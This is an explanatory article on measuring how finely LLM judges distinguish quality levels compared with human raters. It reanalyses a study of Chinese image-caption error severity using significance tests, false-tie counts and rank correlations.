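# Testing whether an automated rater separates quality levels as finely as people do

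## What it means for a rater to tell quality levels apart

An automated rater is a program that scores the quality of outputs, such as translations, summaries or image captions, in place of a person. Most automated raters today are large language models, and a model used this way is usually called a judge. A developer gives the judge an output and instructions, such as to rate a caption from 0 to 100, and the judge returns a score.

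Before relying on an automated judge, developers generally check it against people, mostly by testing whether its scores rise and fall with human scores. A judge can pass this check and still be of little use for telling quality levels apart. Its scores may rank several kinds of error by severity exactly as people do, yet differ so little compared with their random variation that nobody could say which differences are real. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. Scores from ByteDance's model Doubao ranked kinds of caption error as people do, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

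Human ratings come from laboratory sessions or crowdsourcing, and both are slow. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for replacing human raters with LLM judges: the judges take far less effort, and their advocates claim more reliable results from one round of evaluation to the next. They tested 11 models on 20 datasets that already had human annotations. GPT-4o was the strongest on average, but its correlation with graded human ratings ranged from 0.17 on one set of translations to 0.82 on a set of worked answers to mathematics problems. They recommend validating a judge on the task at hand before using it.

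The methods for validating an automated rater are fairly settled. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists the usual measures: correlation with human ratings, rank correlation between systems, agreement with human preferences between two outputs, and agreement with pooled human labels. None of them measures how small a difference in quality the rater can detect. Defining that precisely requires a few terms from statistics.

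### Means, noise and significance

Suppose a judge scores 50 captions that all get the colour of a garment wrong and 50 that all get a person's age wrong. Each group is a category, a set of items that share one known defect. If the two categories have different mean scores, this may be because one error is worse than the other, or only because of which captions happened to be sampled.

Two measures of variation help separate these explanations. The standard deviation describes how widely scores scatter around their mean. The standard error describes how much the mean would typically vary if someone repeated the study, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores. In *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, Habibzadeh (2025) gives a medical example in which blood sugar in 36 people has a mean of 106 and a standard deviation of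 30. The standard error is therefore 30/6, or 5, and the 95% confidence interval for the population mean runs from about 96 to 116. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many people. For two independent groups, the standard error of the difference between their means is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

A p-value is a probability calculated from a gap and its standard error. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here the model assumes no true difference between the categories. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less, which in a large sample means the gap is at least 1.96 times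 its standard error.

The size of the gap therefore doesn't show by itself whether a rater can tell two quality levels apart. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe two hypothetical trials with the same observed difference of 3. The standard error is 2 in the first trial and 1 in the second, which gives p-values of 0.13 and 0.003, so only the second result is statistically significant.

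Statistical power is the probability that a test will come out significant if a true difference of a stated size exists. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, which is the significance threshold, power is only about 50%, because the estimate will fall below the threshold as often as above it. Reaching the customary 80% requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors.

Effect size leaves out the sample size. The common version, Cohen's d, is the gap between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but the *Veterinarians’ brief guide to confidence intervals, standardized effect size* notes that he warned these labels depend on the field. Because adding captions shrinks the standard error but doesn't systematically change the effect size, the effect size better describes how far apart a rater's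 scores place two categories.

### Resolution, order and agreement on single items

A rater's resolution is the smallest true difference in quality that it can reliably detect with a stated number of items and ratings. A reasonable default for "reliably" is 80% power at the 5% significance level. The number of items and ratings is part of the definition because the same rater can have one resolution with 50 captions per category and another with 500.

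*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) makes the same point about whole benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on which a judge scores the answers of competing systems. Such a benchmark has a limited resolution, which almost nobody reports. Anand measured it as the minimum detectable difference, which is 1.96 times the standard error of the gap between two systems. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, this difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points, less than half of the lowest of those values. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, which probably makes the benchmarks look coarser than they would with a well-chosen panel.

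Order is a different property, concerning only which category or system ranks above which. A common measure of it is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Agreement on single items is also a separate property, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines as the share of samples on which judge and human give the same result. Researchers often prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches, so 0 means the agreement chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.

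A rater can agree weakly with people on single contests and still rank systems much as people do. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges re-judge 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user sees answers from two anonymous systems and votes for the better one. On single contests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 with the human vote. Yet its ranking of the nine systems had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, which means that 34 of the 36 pairs stood in the same order. This can happen because a single vote reflects one user's taste on one occasion, and much of that variation cancels out when each pair of systems meets around a hundred times or more.

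A rater can also rank items well but separate quality levels poorly, because a ranking uses only the direction of each gap. A gap of a tenth of a point counts the same as a gap of 30 points. Rankings hide exaggerated gaps too. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and one human rater scored 20 pairs of program listings, each with raw output from a decompiler and a version tidied by a language model. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the judge's gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times the human's. One human rater and 20 pairs are too few to settle which of the two was wrong, but they are enough to show that a rank correlation would not have revealed the disagreement.

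### Four decisions about one pair

To see a rater's resolution, an evaluator compares the categories two at a time. Four categories give six pairs. For each pair, the evaluator runs one test on the human panel's scores and another on the judge's. Each test has three possible results: A is better, B is better, or there is no significant difference. Together, the two tests have nine possible combinations of results, which are grouped into four kinds of decision. The names for these kinds come from video-quality research, where ITU's *Methodological framework for specifying accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics* (2004) set them out.

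| | Judge: A better | Judge: no significant difference | Judge: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel: A better** | correct decision | false tie | false ranking |
| **Panel: no significant difference** | false differentiation | correct decision | false differentiation |
| **Panel: B better** | false ranking | false tie | correct decision |

A false tie occurs when the panel's scores for two categories differ significantly but the judge's do not. A false differentiation occurs when the judge's scores differ significantly but the panel's do not. A false ranking occurs when both differ significantly, but in opposite directions. Calling these results "false" treats the panel as the standard, which is a working assumption because the panel's scores also come from a finite sample.

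The figures that Han and Kim publish allow a real count of this sort, with systems in place of categories. Human votes showed a significant difference on 23 pairs of systems, and the judges' verdicts on those pairs divide as follows. (False differentiations cannot occur here, because the count leaves out every pair on which the votes showed no significant difference.)

| Judge | Correct decisions | False ties | False rankings | Kendall's tau |
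|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0.17 |

Sonnet and Opus have the same tau but different numbers of false ties, so the rank correlation does not determine how many false ties a model has. Luna's problem is worse than coarseness, because when its verdicts separated two systems, they favoured the wrong one half the time. The two larger Anthropic models also did worse than the small one. Han and Kim cautiously interpret this as evidence about which models' preferences resemble those of Arena voters, not about which models' verdicts are more correct.

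### An invented example

A made-up example shows the problem in isolation. There are four categories of faulty caption, A to D, with 50 captions in each. Each rater gives every caption one score, and the scores are independent. The human means are 30, 45, 60 and 75, and the standard error of the difference between any two of them is 4. The judge's means are 58, 60, 62 and 64, with a standard error of 2.5 on each difference.

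| Pairs | Human gap | Gap ÷ standard error | Judge's gap | Gap ÷ standard error | Judge's p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D | 15 | 3.75 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | false tie |
| A–C, B–D | 30 | 7.5 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.11 | false tie |
| A–D | 45 | 11.25 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.016 | correct |

All six human gaps are well above the 1.96 threshold, but only the widest of the judge's gaps exceeds it. The two sets of means still correlate at exactly 1.0, because each of the judge's means equals 54 plus the human mean divided by 7.5. A validation study that reported this correlation would describe the judge as perfect, even though five of its six decisions would be false ties.

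The judge in this example compresses a range of 45 points on the human scale to 6. The problem is this compression rather than noise, since the judge's standard error is smaller than the panel's. With 50 captions per category, the standard errors imply that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 for the panel and 12.5 for the judge. The effect size between neighbouring categories is therefore 0.75 for the panel and 0.16 for the judge.

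The judge's resolution is coarser than the panel's when both are measured in human points. At 80% power, the panel's resolution is 2.8 × 4, or about 11 points. The judge's is 2.8 × 2.5, or 7 points on its own scale, but each of those points stands for 7.5 human points. That makes its resolution about 52 human points, more than the whole distance from the worst category to the best. The significant result for A and D was therefore partly luck. If the true gap were 6 points on the judge's scale, a repeat of the study would find it about two times in three.

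A compressed scale does no harm by itself, because resolution depends on both the gap between categories and the noise in the scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes dividing the range of quality in a judge's estimates by the range in human estimates. For the raw means above, that ratio would be 6/45, or 0.13, which correctly indicates a narrow scale. But if the judge's standard error were 0.5 instead of 2.5, neighbouring categories would be four standard errors apart and all six pairs would separate, although the ratio would still be 0.13.

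Whether a rater tells two quality levels apart also depends on the amount of data. If the same judge scored 400 captions per category, with the same means and scatter, the standard error of a difference would fall to about 0.88, a gap of 2 points would become significant, and the five false ties would disappear. If the human panel scored only ten captions per category, its standard error would rise to about 8.9, and people too would fail to separate the three neighbouring pairs. To detect a neighbouring gap with 80% power, the panel needs about 28 captions per category and the judge about 610.

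The choice of items matters in the same way. If the four kinds of error had been closer in severity, say 5 points apart on the human scale, the original panel could not have told adjacent kinds apart either. Anand similarly found that when only ten current frontier models were compared, differences between systems accounted for just 1.9 to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four sets of questions.

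A non-significant result depends on the judge, the items and the sample size. Greenland and colleagues stress that a large p-value often means only that the data cannot discriminate among many competing hypotheses, including "no difference". If a judge finds no significant difference between two kinds of error, the judge may be coarse, the errors may be nearly equal in severity, or the study may have been too small.

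## The image-caption study that reported the problem

Sun and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they found that many of the differences between Doubao's ratings of the error types were not significant. Their experiment builds on an earlier one in *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the captions and the four kinds of error.

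### Captions with one wrong character

Van Miltenburg and colleagues wanted to know why automatic metrics agree so poorly with human ratings of image captions. Metrics such as BLEU score a caption by how much of its wording overlaps with a correct caption, so they treat all wrong words alike, whereas people may consider some errors worse than others. To test this, the researchers took seven photographs from MS COCO, a public image collection, wrote a correct Chinese caption for each, and made four faulty versions of every caption by changing a single character. One photograph shows a man in a yellow shirt playing tennis. Its faulty captions describe a woman (a gender error), a boy (age), a yellow coat (clothing type) and a purple shirt (clothing colour). Because all four are equally far from the correct wording, an overlap metric gives them the same score.

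The raters were 61 volunteers recruited through social media, most of them Taiwanese. Each rated all 28 faulty captions on a slider from 0 to 100, with the photograph and the correct caption in view. Captions with colour errors got the lowest mean score, 36.5, followed by those with errors in gender (41.0), clothing type (45.9) and age (50.6).

The researchers compared the error types in pairs and corrected for having run six tests. Three differences, ranging from 9.4 to 14.1 points, were significant. Colour errors scored below both age and clothing-type errors, and gender errors scored below age errors. The other three differences, between 4.5 and 4.9 points, were not significant, though two would have been without the correction (p = 0.035 and 0.046).

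Raters treated colour errors as more serious than the researchers had expected. The researchers had thought raters would forgive these errors, because colour words have vague boundaries and a garment's colour matters less than its function. They later suggested that raters were severe because a blatantly wrong colour is visible at a glance.

They also found that, among captions with age errors, those that turned an adult into a child scored 9 points lower than those that turned a child into an adult. This may be because every caption began with a polite counting word that sounds odd before "boy" or "girl". The 9-point difference is about as large as the difference between the scores for age and gender errors, so the mean score for age errors depends heavily on which age errors the captions contain.

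Heracleous (2022) repeated the experiment with English speakers in a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Gradations of error severity in Automatic Image Descriptions in English*. Participants' ratings also differed by error type, both when they judged from the picture and when they judged from text alone.

### The 2025 experiment

Sun and colleagues kept the four error types and the one-character rule. They used nine photographs. Five came from MS COCO, and four came from elsewhere on the internet because language models may have been trained on the MS COCO images. Two native speakers of Mandarin wrote the captions and chose clear-cut errors, such as blue for red rather than orange for red. One photograph was for practice, and the other eight had 32 faulty captions in total.

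Each faulty caption appeared in two conditions, making 64 stimuli. In the image condition, the rater saw it with the photograph. In the text condition, the rater saw it with the correct caption and no photograph. Raters in the 2020 set-up had both the photograph and the correct caption. Sun and colleagues removed the correct caption from the image condition in case reading it first biased the ratings.

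The human raters were 25 university students, who rated all 64 stimuli in a laboratory on a slider from 0 to 100. They knew the descriptions were attributed to an AI system, but not that every one contained an error. A power calculation had suggested that 18 participants would be enough.

Four models did the same task. GPT-4o and Doubao accept images and took part in both conditions. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 read only text, so they took part only in the text condition. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length before answering. Each model scored each stimulus three times, which gave 24 scores per error type in each condition, compared with 200 from the panel. This imbalance affects every significance test below.

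The models' instructions also differed from the students'. The prompts described the model as an expert in evaluating caption systems. The prompt for the text condition also listed closeness in meaning, coverage of information and soundness of expression as criteria to consider, while the prompt for the image condition left the criteria to the model's judgement.

Sun and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects model to the scores. This is a kind of regression for data that come in related groups, such as all the ratings from one student. They then tested each pair of error types, correcting for multiple comparisons with Tukey's method for the two conditions pooled and Holm's method for each condition separately.

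### How the students and the models scored the errors

The published regression coefficients give the mean scores of the panel and of the two models that accept images.

| Error | Students, image | Students, text | GPT-4o, image | GPT-4o, text | Doubao, image | Doubao, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25.2 | 25.7 | 36.7 | 70.2 | 25.4 | 44.2 |
| Colour | 32.7 | 38.5 | 47.9 | 79.4 | 28.8 | 62.1 |
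| Age | 52.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 78.1 | 39.2 | 66.3 |
| Clothing type | 53.4 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 87.1 | 34.6 | 69.6 |

In both conditions, the students judged gender errors the most severe, then colour, then age, then clothing type. The 2020 order was colour, gender, clothing type, age. Sun and colleagues had predicted that the order would be the same. They rejected that hypothesis and suggested that the laboratory setting and the missing correct caption might explain the change. But the only changes were that gender swapped places with colour, and age with clothing type, and the 2020 study had found no significant difference within either pair. The students agreed with the 2020 volunteers about which error was worse in every pair where that study had found a significant difference.

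The models were much more lenient when they compared two texts. Averaged over the four errors, scores were higher in the text condition than in the image condition by 31 points for GPT-4o, 29 for Doubao, and less than 3 for the students. A general shift like this doesn't affect how well a rater separates error types within one condition, but it would matter to anyone using a fixed pass mark.

Seeing the image lowered the students' scores for colour errors by 7.6 points and for clothing-type errors by 7.8 points, relative to age errors, and both effects were significant. Doubao's effects were almost the same size, at 6.3 and 7.9 points. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe them as "very small" and conclude that images do not influence the models as they influence people. Doubao's effects were not significant because their standard error was 5.0 points, against 2.9 for the students. The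 two raters do seem to differ on gender errors, however, which Doubao treated as relatively worse in the text condition.

### Checking the claim about Doubao

The next table gives the difference in mean score for every pair. A positive number means the rater's order matched the students' overall order, and "n.s." marks a difference that was not significant after correction.

| Higher-scored error − lower-scored error | Students, text | Students, image | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, image | Doubao, text | Doubao, image | DeepSeek-V3, text | DeepSeek-R1, text |
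|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour − gender | 12.8 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 | 17.9 | 3.3 n.s. | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Age − colour | 12.5 | 20.1 | −1.3 n.s. | −2.1 n.s. | 4.2 n.s. | 10.4 | −1.0 n.s. | −4.4 n.s. |
| Type − age | 8.4 | 0.6 n.s. | 9.0 | 12.9 | 3.3 n.s. | −4.6 n.s. | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Age − gender | 25.3 | 27.6 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 22.1 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 13.3 |
| Type − colour | 20.9 | 20.7 | 7.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 n.s. | 5.8 n.s. | 7.3 | 6.5 |
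| Type − gender | 33.7 | 28.2 | 16.9 | 22.1 | 25.4 | 9.2 | 24.0 | 24.2 |

Sun and colleagues draw two conclusions about Doubao from these results. The first is that it was the only model to reproduce the human order. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models scored colour errors slightly higher than age errors, whereas the students scored them much lower. Doubao's order matches the students' in the text condition. In the image condition it puts clothing type below age, which Sun and colleagues discount because neither Doubao nor the students showed a significant difference between the two there. That is fair for the image condition, but when the two conditions are pooled, the students' difference of 4.5 points between age and clothing type is significant, and Doubao's difference is 0.6 points in the other direction.

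Their other conclusion is that Doubao's scores leave most of the differences between error types statistically insignificant, so using it as an evaluator could lead to different conclusions from human evaluation. "Most" overstates the published results. In the separate conditions, six of Doubao's 12 differences were not significant. One of those six, between age and clothing type with the image in view, was not significant for the students either. In the pooled analysis, only one of the six pairs of error types did not differ significantly. Recalculating the tests for the students, GPT-4o and Doubao from the regression coefficients gives the same result for every pair.

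Counting the four kinds of decision, with the students as the standard, gives the following tally.

| Judge | Condition | Correct decisions | False ties | False differentiations | False rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | text | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubao | image | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | text | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | image | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | text | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
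| DeepSeek-R1 | text | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubao | pooled | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | pooled | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Across the text and image conditions, Doubao made 7 correct decisions out of 12 and GPT-4o made 9. The difference comes entirely from the text condition. With images, each model made 4 correct decisions, and one of GPT-4o's errors was a false differentiation. It scored clothing-type errors 12.9 points above age errors, though the students saw almost no difference between them. The two models are tied in the pooled analysis.

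A compressed scale does not explain Doubao's extra false ties in the text condition, since its means there spanned 25 points, against 17 for GPT-4o. For the pair clothing type and colour, Doubao's difference of 7.5 points was not significant, while GPT-4o's 7.7 and the smaller differences from the two DeepSeek models were. Doubao's standard error for a difference was 3.5 points and GPT-4o's was 3.2. Before correction, Doubao's difference would have a p-value of about 0.03. Pooling the text and image conditions changed the result so much because it doubled the number of scores. For the same pair, neither Doubao's 7.5 points in the text condition nor its 5.8 in the image condition was significant, but their average of 6.7 was.

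GPT-4o's false tie in the pooled analysis looks more serious. It scored colour errors 1.7 points above age errors, with a standard error of about 2.2, so the 95% confidence interval allows a difference of at most 2.7 points in the students' direction, compared with the students' own difference of 16.3. More runs on these captions would be unlikely to produce a difference close to that. GPT-4o separated the other five pairs, so it disagrees with the students specifically about colour rather than being unable to tell errors apart in general.

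Sun and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises because human brains process colour through distinct mechanisms that the models lack, while the models have learned the social norms that make gender errors seem severe. The experiment did not test either idea. The students also marked colour errors well below age errors in the text condition, where they saw no photograph, so the effect does not depend on seeing the colour. Models that accept images may also misjudge an error they can see. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that one judge failed to mark down an answer that contradicted the image in 30.5% of cases, and another in 23.5%. Failures in which the judge could describe the image correctly when asked directly were at least as common as failures of perception.

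### The correlations and the choice of DeepSeek-V3

Sun and colleagues recommend DeepSeek-V3 as the evaluator, although Doubao came closest to the human order. They recommend it because it was the cheapest of the four and its scores correlated most highly with the students' in both conditions. They report Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlations, which use only the ranks.

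| Judge and input | Pearson, students with text | Spearman, students with text | Pearson, students with image | Spearman, students with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, image | – | – | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Doubao, text | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Doubao, image | – | – | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3, text | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, text | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

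DeepSeek-V3 leads in only two of the four columns. Doubao has the highest Spearman correlation with the students who judged from text, and DeepSeek-R1 has the highest Pearson correlation with the ratings made from images. The margins are also tiny. If each correlation is computed from the 32 captions in one condition, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3's 0.78 runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.89, and the other three models' correlations fall well within it.

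Sun and colleagues were surprised that models given only text matched the image-based human ratings better than models given the image, and they suggest that text may be the more effective input. Text did better on the Spearman correlations, where Doubao scored 0.75 with text and 0.54 with images, but the Pearson correlations are nearly the same for both inputs and very slightly favour the image.

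DeepSeek-V3 is still a reasonable choice. In the text condition, it made five correct decisions out of six, two more than Doubao. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did equally well, and all three models had a false tie on the same pair, age and colour. Sun and colleagues warn that DeepSeek-V3 may struggle with captions that contain many colour errors.

### Newer models

All four models are now out of date, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. Researchers do use newer models to judge severity. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), for example, uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash to rate, on a five-level scale, how much damage each error does in text transcribed from images.

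The closest recent work on captions is *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), in which Google's Gemini scored how similar machine descriptions of images were to human ones. Similarity fell most when a description missed, misidentified or invented an object, and less when the error was a misunderstanding of the scene as a whole. These averages suggest a ranking of errors by severity, but they don't show whether Gemini distinguishes the same pairs of errors as a human panel does.

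Other recent studies mostly check whether automated raters put items in the right order. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades the severity of factual errors by 21 language models. Its validation study, with three human raters and 519 items, supported the LLM judges' ranking with a correlation of 0.89. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) planted defects of graded severity in computer programs. All four judges reliably distinguished broken programs from harmlessly edited ones. Their scores also fell further for worse defects, but the rank correlation between severity and the drop in score ranged from only 0.25 for Claude to 0.37 for Gemini.

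*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) compares the size of the scores as well as the rankings. GPT-4o and human annotators graded 120 descriptions of scientific figures, written by four models, under a scheme that records the type and severity of each error. GPT-4o flagged an accuracy error in every description where the annotators had, but it systematically underrated severity. The two rankings of the four models had a Spearman correlation of 0.80, meaning that one neighbouring pair changed places. GPT-4o's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 9.4 points for Gemma 3 27B's descriptions and 25.6 points for GPT-5.2's, so its estimate of the gap between those two models differed from the annotators' by about 16 points.

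## Why the right order is not enough

Sun and colleagues name Doubao as the model that best replicates human judgement because it was the only one that reproduced the students' order of severity. The strength of this evidence depends on how easily a rater could match the order by chance, whether raters who share an order also agree about systems that make several kinds of error, and whether an order can show that a difference is real.

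### How much a matching order proves

There are 24 ways to order four categories, so a judge guessing at random would match the human order about 4% of the time. But Sun and colleagues tested four models, and the chance that at least one of four independent guesses matches is 1 − (23/24)⁴, or about 16%. GPT-4o and Doubao each produced two orders, one from text and one from images, which brings the total to six guesses and the chance to about 23%.

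These calculations assume that the models guess independently, but their orders clearly weren't independent, since GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models gave the same one. Han and Kim found a similar overlap in their chatbot contests. When three judges from different companies all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of contests, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were unrelated. Some of that overlap may come from odd votes, since each contest has only one human vote. If guesses tend to coincide, four models provide fewer than four separate chances of a lucky match, and the probability of getting one is somewhere between 4% and 16%.

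Random guessing is also a low standard. In the text condition, all four models gave gender errors the lowest scores and clothing-type errors the highest, as the students did. Only Doubao matched the students' full order, because it alone scored colour errors below age errors. That gap was 4.2 points, with a standard error of 3.5. If each model's published means were exactly right, a repeat of the study would reproduce the students' order only about 70% of the time for Doubao and about a third of the time for GPT-4o, which scored colour errors 1.3 points above age errors.

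Human rankings vary too. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the number of pairs they order the same way, subtracting the number they order in opposite ways, and dividing by the total number of pairs. Four categories make six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, when the rankings disagree on one pair, and (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, when they disagree on two.

| Rater | Order, most severe first | Tau with the 2025 students | Tau with the 2020 volunteers |
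|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 volunteers | colour, gender, type, age | 0.33 | – |
| 2025 students | gender, colour, age, type | – | 0.33 |
| Doubao, text | gender, colour, age, type | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Doubao, image | gender, colour, type, age | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models | gender, age, colour, type | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Measured by tau, GPT-4o agrees with the students better than the 2020 volunteers do. But tau counts every disagreement equally, which is misleading here. The volunteers and the students disagree only about pairs that van Miltenburg and colleagues had found too close to separate. GPT-4o's one disagreement with the students is more serious, because it is about colour and age errors, which both panels put more than 12 points apart, in the same direction.

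With four categories, tau can take only seven values, and a random order scores 0.67 or higher one time in six. Even a perfect match isn't significant in a two-sided test, because the reversed order counts as equally extreme, which makes p = 2/24, or about 0.08.

Adding categories makes a lucky match less likely, since a random order of six categories is right only one time in 720. But the added categories need to be hard to place. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which discusses judges of search results, warns that including systems of widely varying quality can inflate a rank correlation even if the judge has trouble telling the best ones apart. Suppose a judge orders four similar categories at random, which gives an average tau of 0. Now add four categories that are obviously different from these and from each other, and let the judge place them all correctly. Of the 28 pairs,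 22 are now right and the other six cancel out on average, so the expected tau rises to 22/28, or 0.79, even though the judge still orders the four similar categories at random.

Han and Kim's study shows that tau is still a coarse measure even with nine systems. They simulated judges that disagreed with voters as often as the real ones did, but on randomly chosen contests. Every real judge's tau fell within the range of the simulated values. It was therefore impossible to tell from the ranking alone whether a judge disagreed with voters at random or had a systematic preference. A separate analysis, however, showed that some judges did favour their own company's systems.

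### Systems that make several kinds of error

A developer usually wants to compare captioning systems, and a real system makes a mixture of errors. A system's average score therefore depends on both the order of the categories and the distances between them.

Doubao and the students put gender, colour and clothing-type errors in the same order, but they could still prefer different systems. For example, one imaginary system makes exactly one colour error in every caption. Another also makes one error per caption, but half are gender errors and half are clothing-type errors. In the text condition, the students' mean scores were 25.7 for gender errors, 38.5 for colour and 59.3 for clothing type, so they would prefer the second system, with an average of 42.5 against 38.5. Doubao's means for the same errors were 44.2, 62.1 and 69.6, so it would prefer the first, with an average of 62.1 against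 56.9.

This happens because the students and Doubao place colour errors at different points between gender and clothing-type errors. Colour is 38% of the way up from gender to clothing type on the students' scale and 70% on Doubao's. On each scale, a mixed system ties with the colour-only system when that percentage of its errors concern clothing type. If the mixed system's percentage is between 38% and 70%, Doubao and the students will rate different systems higher.

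| Rater | Mixed system's lead over the colour-only system, in points | Share of clothing-type errors that gives a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 students, text | +4.0 | 38% |
| Doubao, text | −5.2 | 70% |
| GPT-4o, text | −0.7 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3, text | −4.7 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1, text | −5.6 | 73% |
| 2020 volunteers | +7.0 | none needed |

The 2020 volunteers gave colour errors lower scores than gender errors, so they would prefer any mixture of gender and clothing-type errors to colour errors alone. The students also prefer the mixed system, even though their order has a tau of only 0.33 with the volunteers' order. Doubao ranks the errors in the same order as the students, with a tau of 1, but prefers the system that makes only colour errors.

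These differences are small, and the example was picked to produce a reversal. The standard errors implied by the published regression give a p-value of about 0.02 for the students' lead of 4.0 points. For Doubao's opposite lead of 5.2 points, the p-value is about 0.09, so Doubao's preference could be due to chance. The difference between the two raters' leads is better supported, with a p-value of about 0.01, but it is based on eight captions per error. The example also assumes one error per caption. Nobody in these studies rated captions with two errors, which might be worse or better than the single-error scores suggest.

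Uniform compression of the scale would not cause a reversal. The invented judge in the first section gave each category a score of 54 plus the human mean divided by 7.5. On that scale, the colour-only system would score 59.1 and the mixed system 59.7. The mixed system's lead shrinks from 4 points to about half a point, but the order stays the same, as it would for every possible mixture. Doubao's scale is uneven. The step from gender to colour takes up 70% of its range, the step from colour to age 16%, and the step from age to clothing type 13%. For the students, the same steps take up 38%, 37% and 25%.

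Two raters agree about every pair of mixtures only if one rater's category means are an exact straight-line function of the other's, with a positive slope. A high correlation isn't enough, since Doubao's four means in the text condition have a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the students' and the reversal still occurs.

Survey researchers know this problem well. A rating from 1 to 5 is ordinal, which means that a higher number is better but the distances between neighbouring numbers may not be equal, as *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) explains. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) describes earlier work showing that some order-preserving change of scale can reverse virtually any finding based on such ratings. It therefore examines how uneven the change has to be, since a reversal that requires an absurdly distorted scale is little cause for concern. In the caption example,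 the distortion is the actual difference between the students' scores and Doubao's.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced can systematically reverse estimated effects, and that more data cannot correct this. It recommends a many-facet Rasch model, in which the odds of receiving one score rather than the score just below it depend on the system's quality, the item's difficulty, the rater's severity and a threshold for that step. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps need not be equal. This could help if a judge uses its scale unevenly, but not if the judge really does treat colour errors as mild, as GPT-4o's scores suggest, because no order-preserving change of scale can move colour back below age.

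The human scores may have the same problem. Ten points on a student's slider may not mean the same near 30 as near 60, so the students' preference for the mixed system could also come from an uneven scale. The example still shows that Doubao cannot replace this panel for this comparison. A researcher could find out which system people actually prefer by showing them sets of captions from both and asking.

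### Whether a difference is real

Two equally good versions of a captioning system will almost always get slightly different average scores by chance, so one will rank above the other. Each version will come out on top about half the time. A developer who releases every new version that ranks above the old one will therefore release about half of the versions that are no better. The same problem affects decisions about which system to reject or which fault to repair first. Before spending money on any of these decisions, the developer needs to know whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would produce.

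Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, tested this directly with older automatic metrics. They collected stories from ten systems, all written for the same 96 prompts, and had three people rate every story on six criteria, such as coherence and surprise. They compared 72 metrics with the human ratings. BaryScore and DepthScore were among the best at tracking systems' average ratings. BaryScore's correlation with empathy ratings was 0.90, and DepthScore's correlation with complexity ratings was 0.96.

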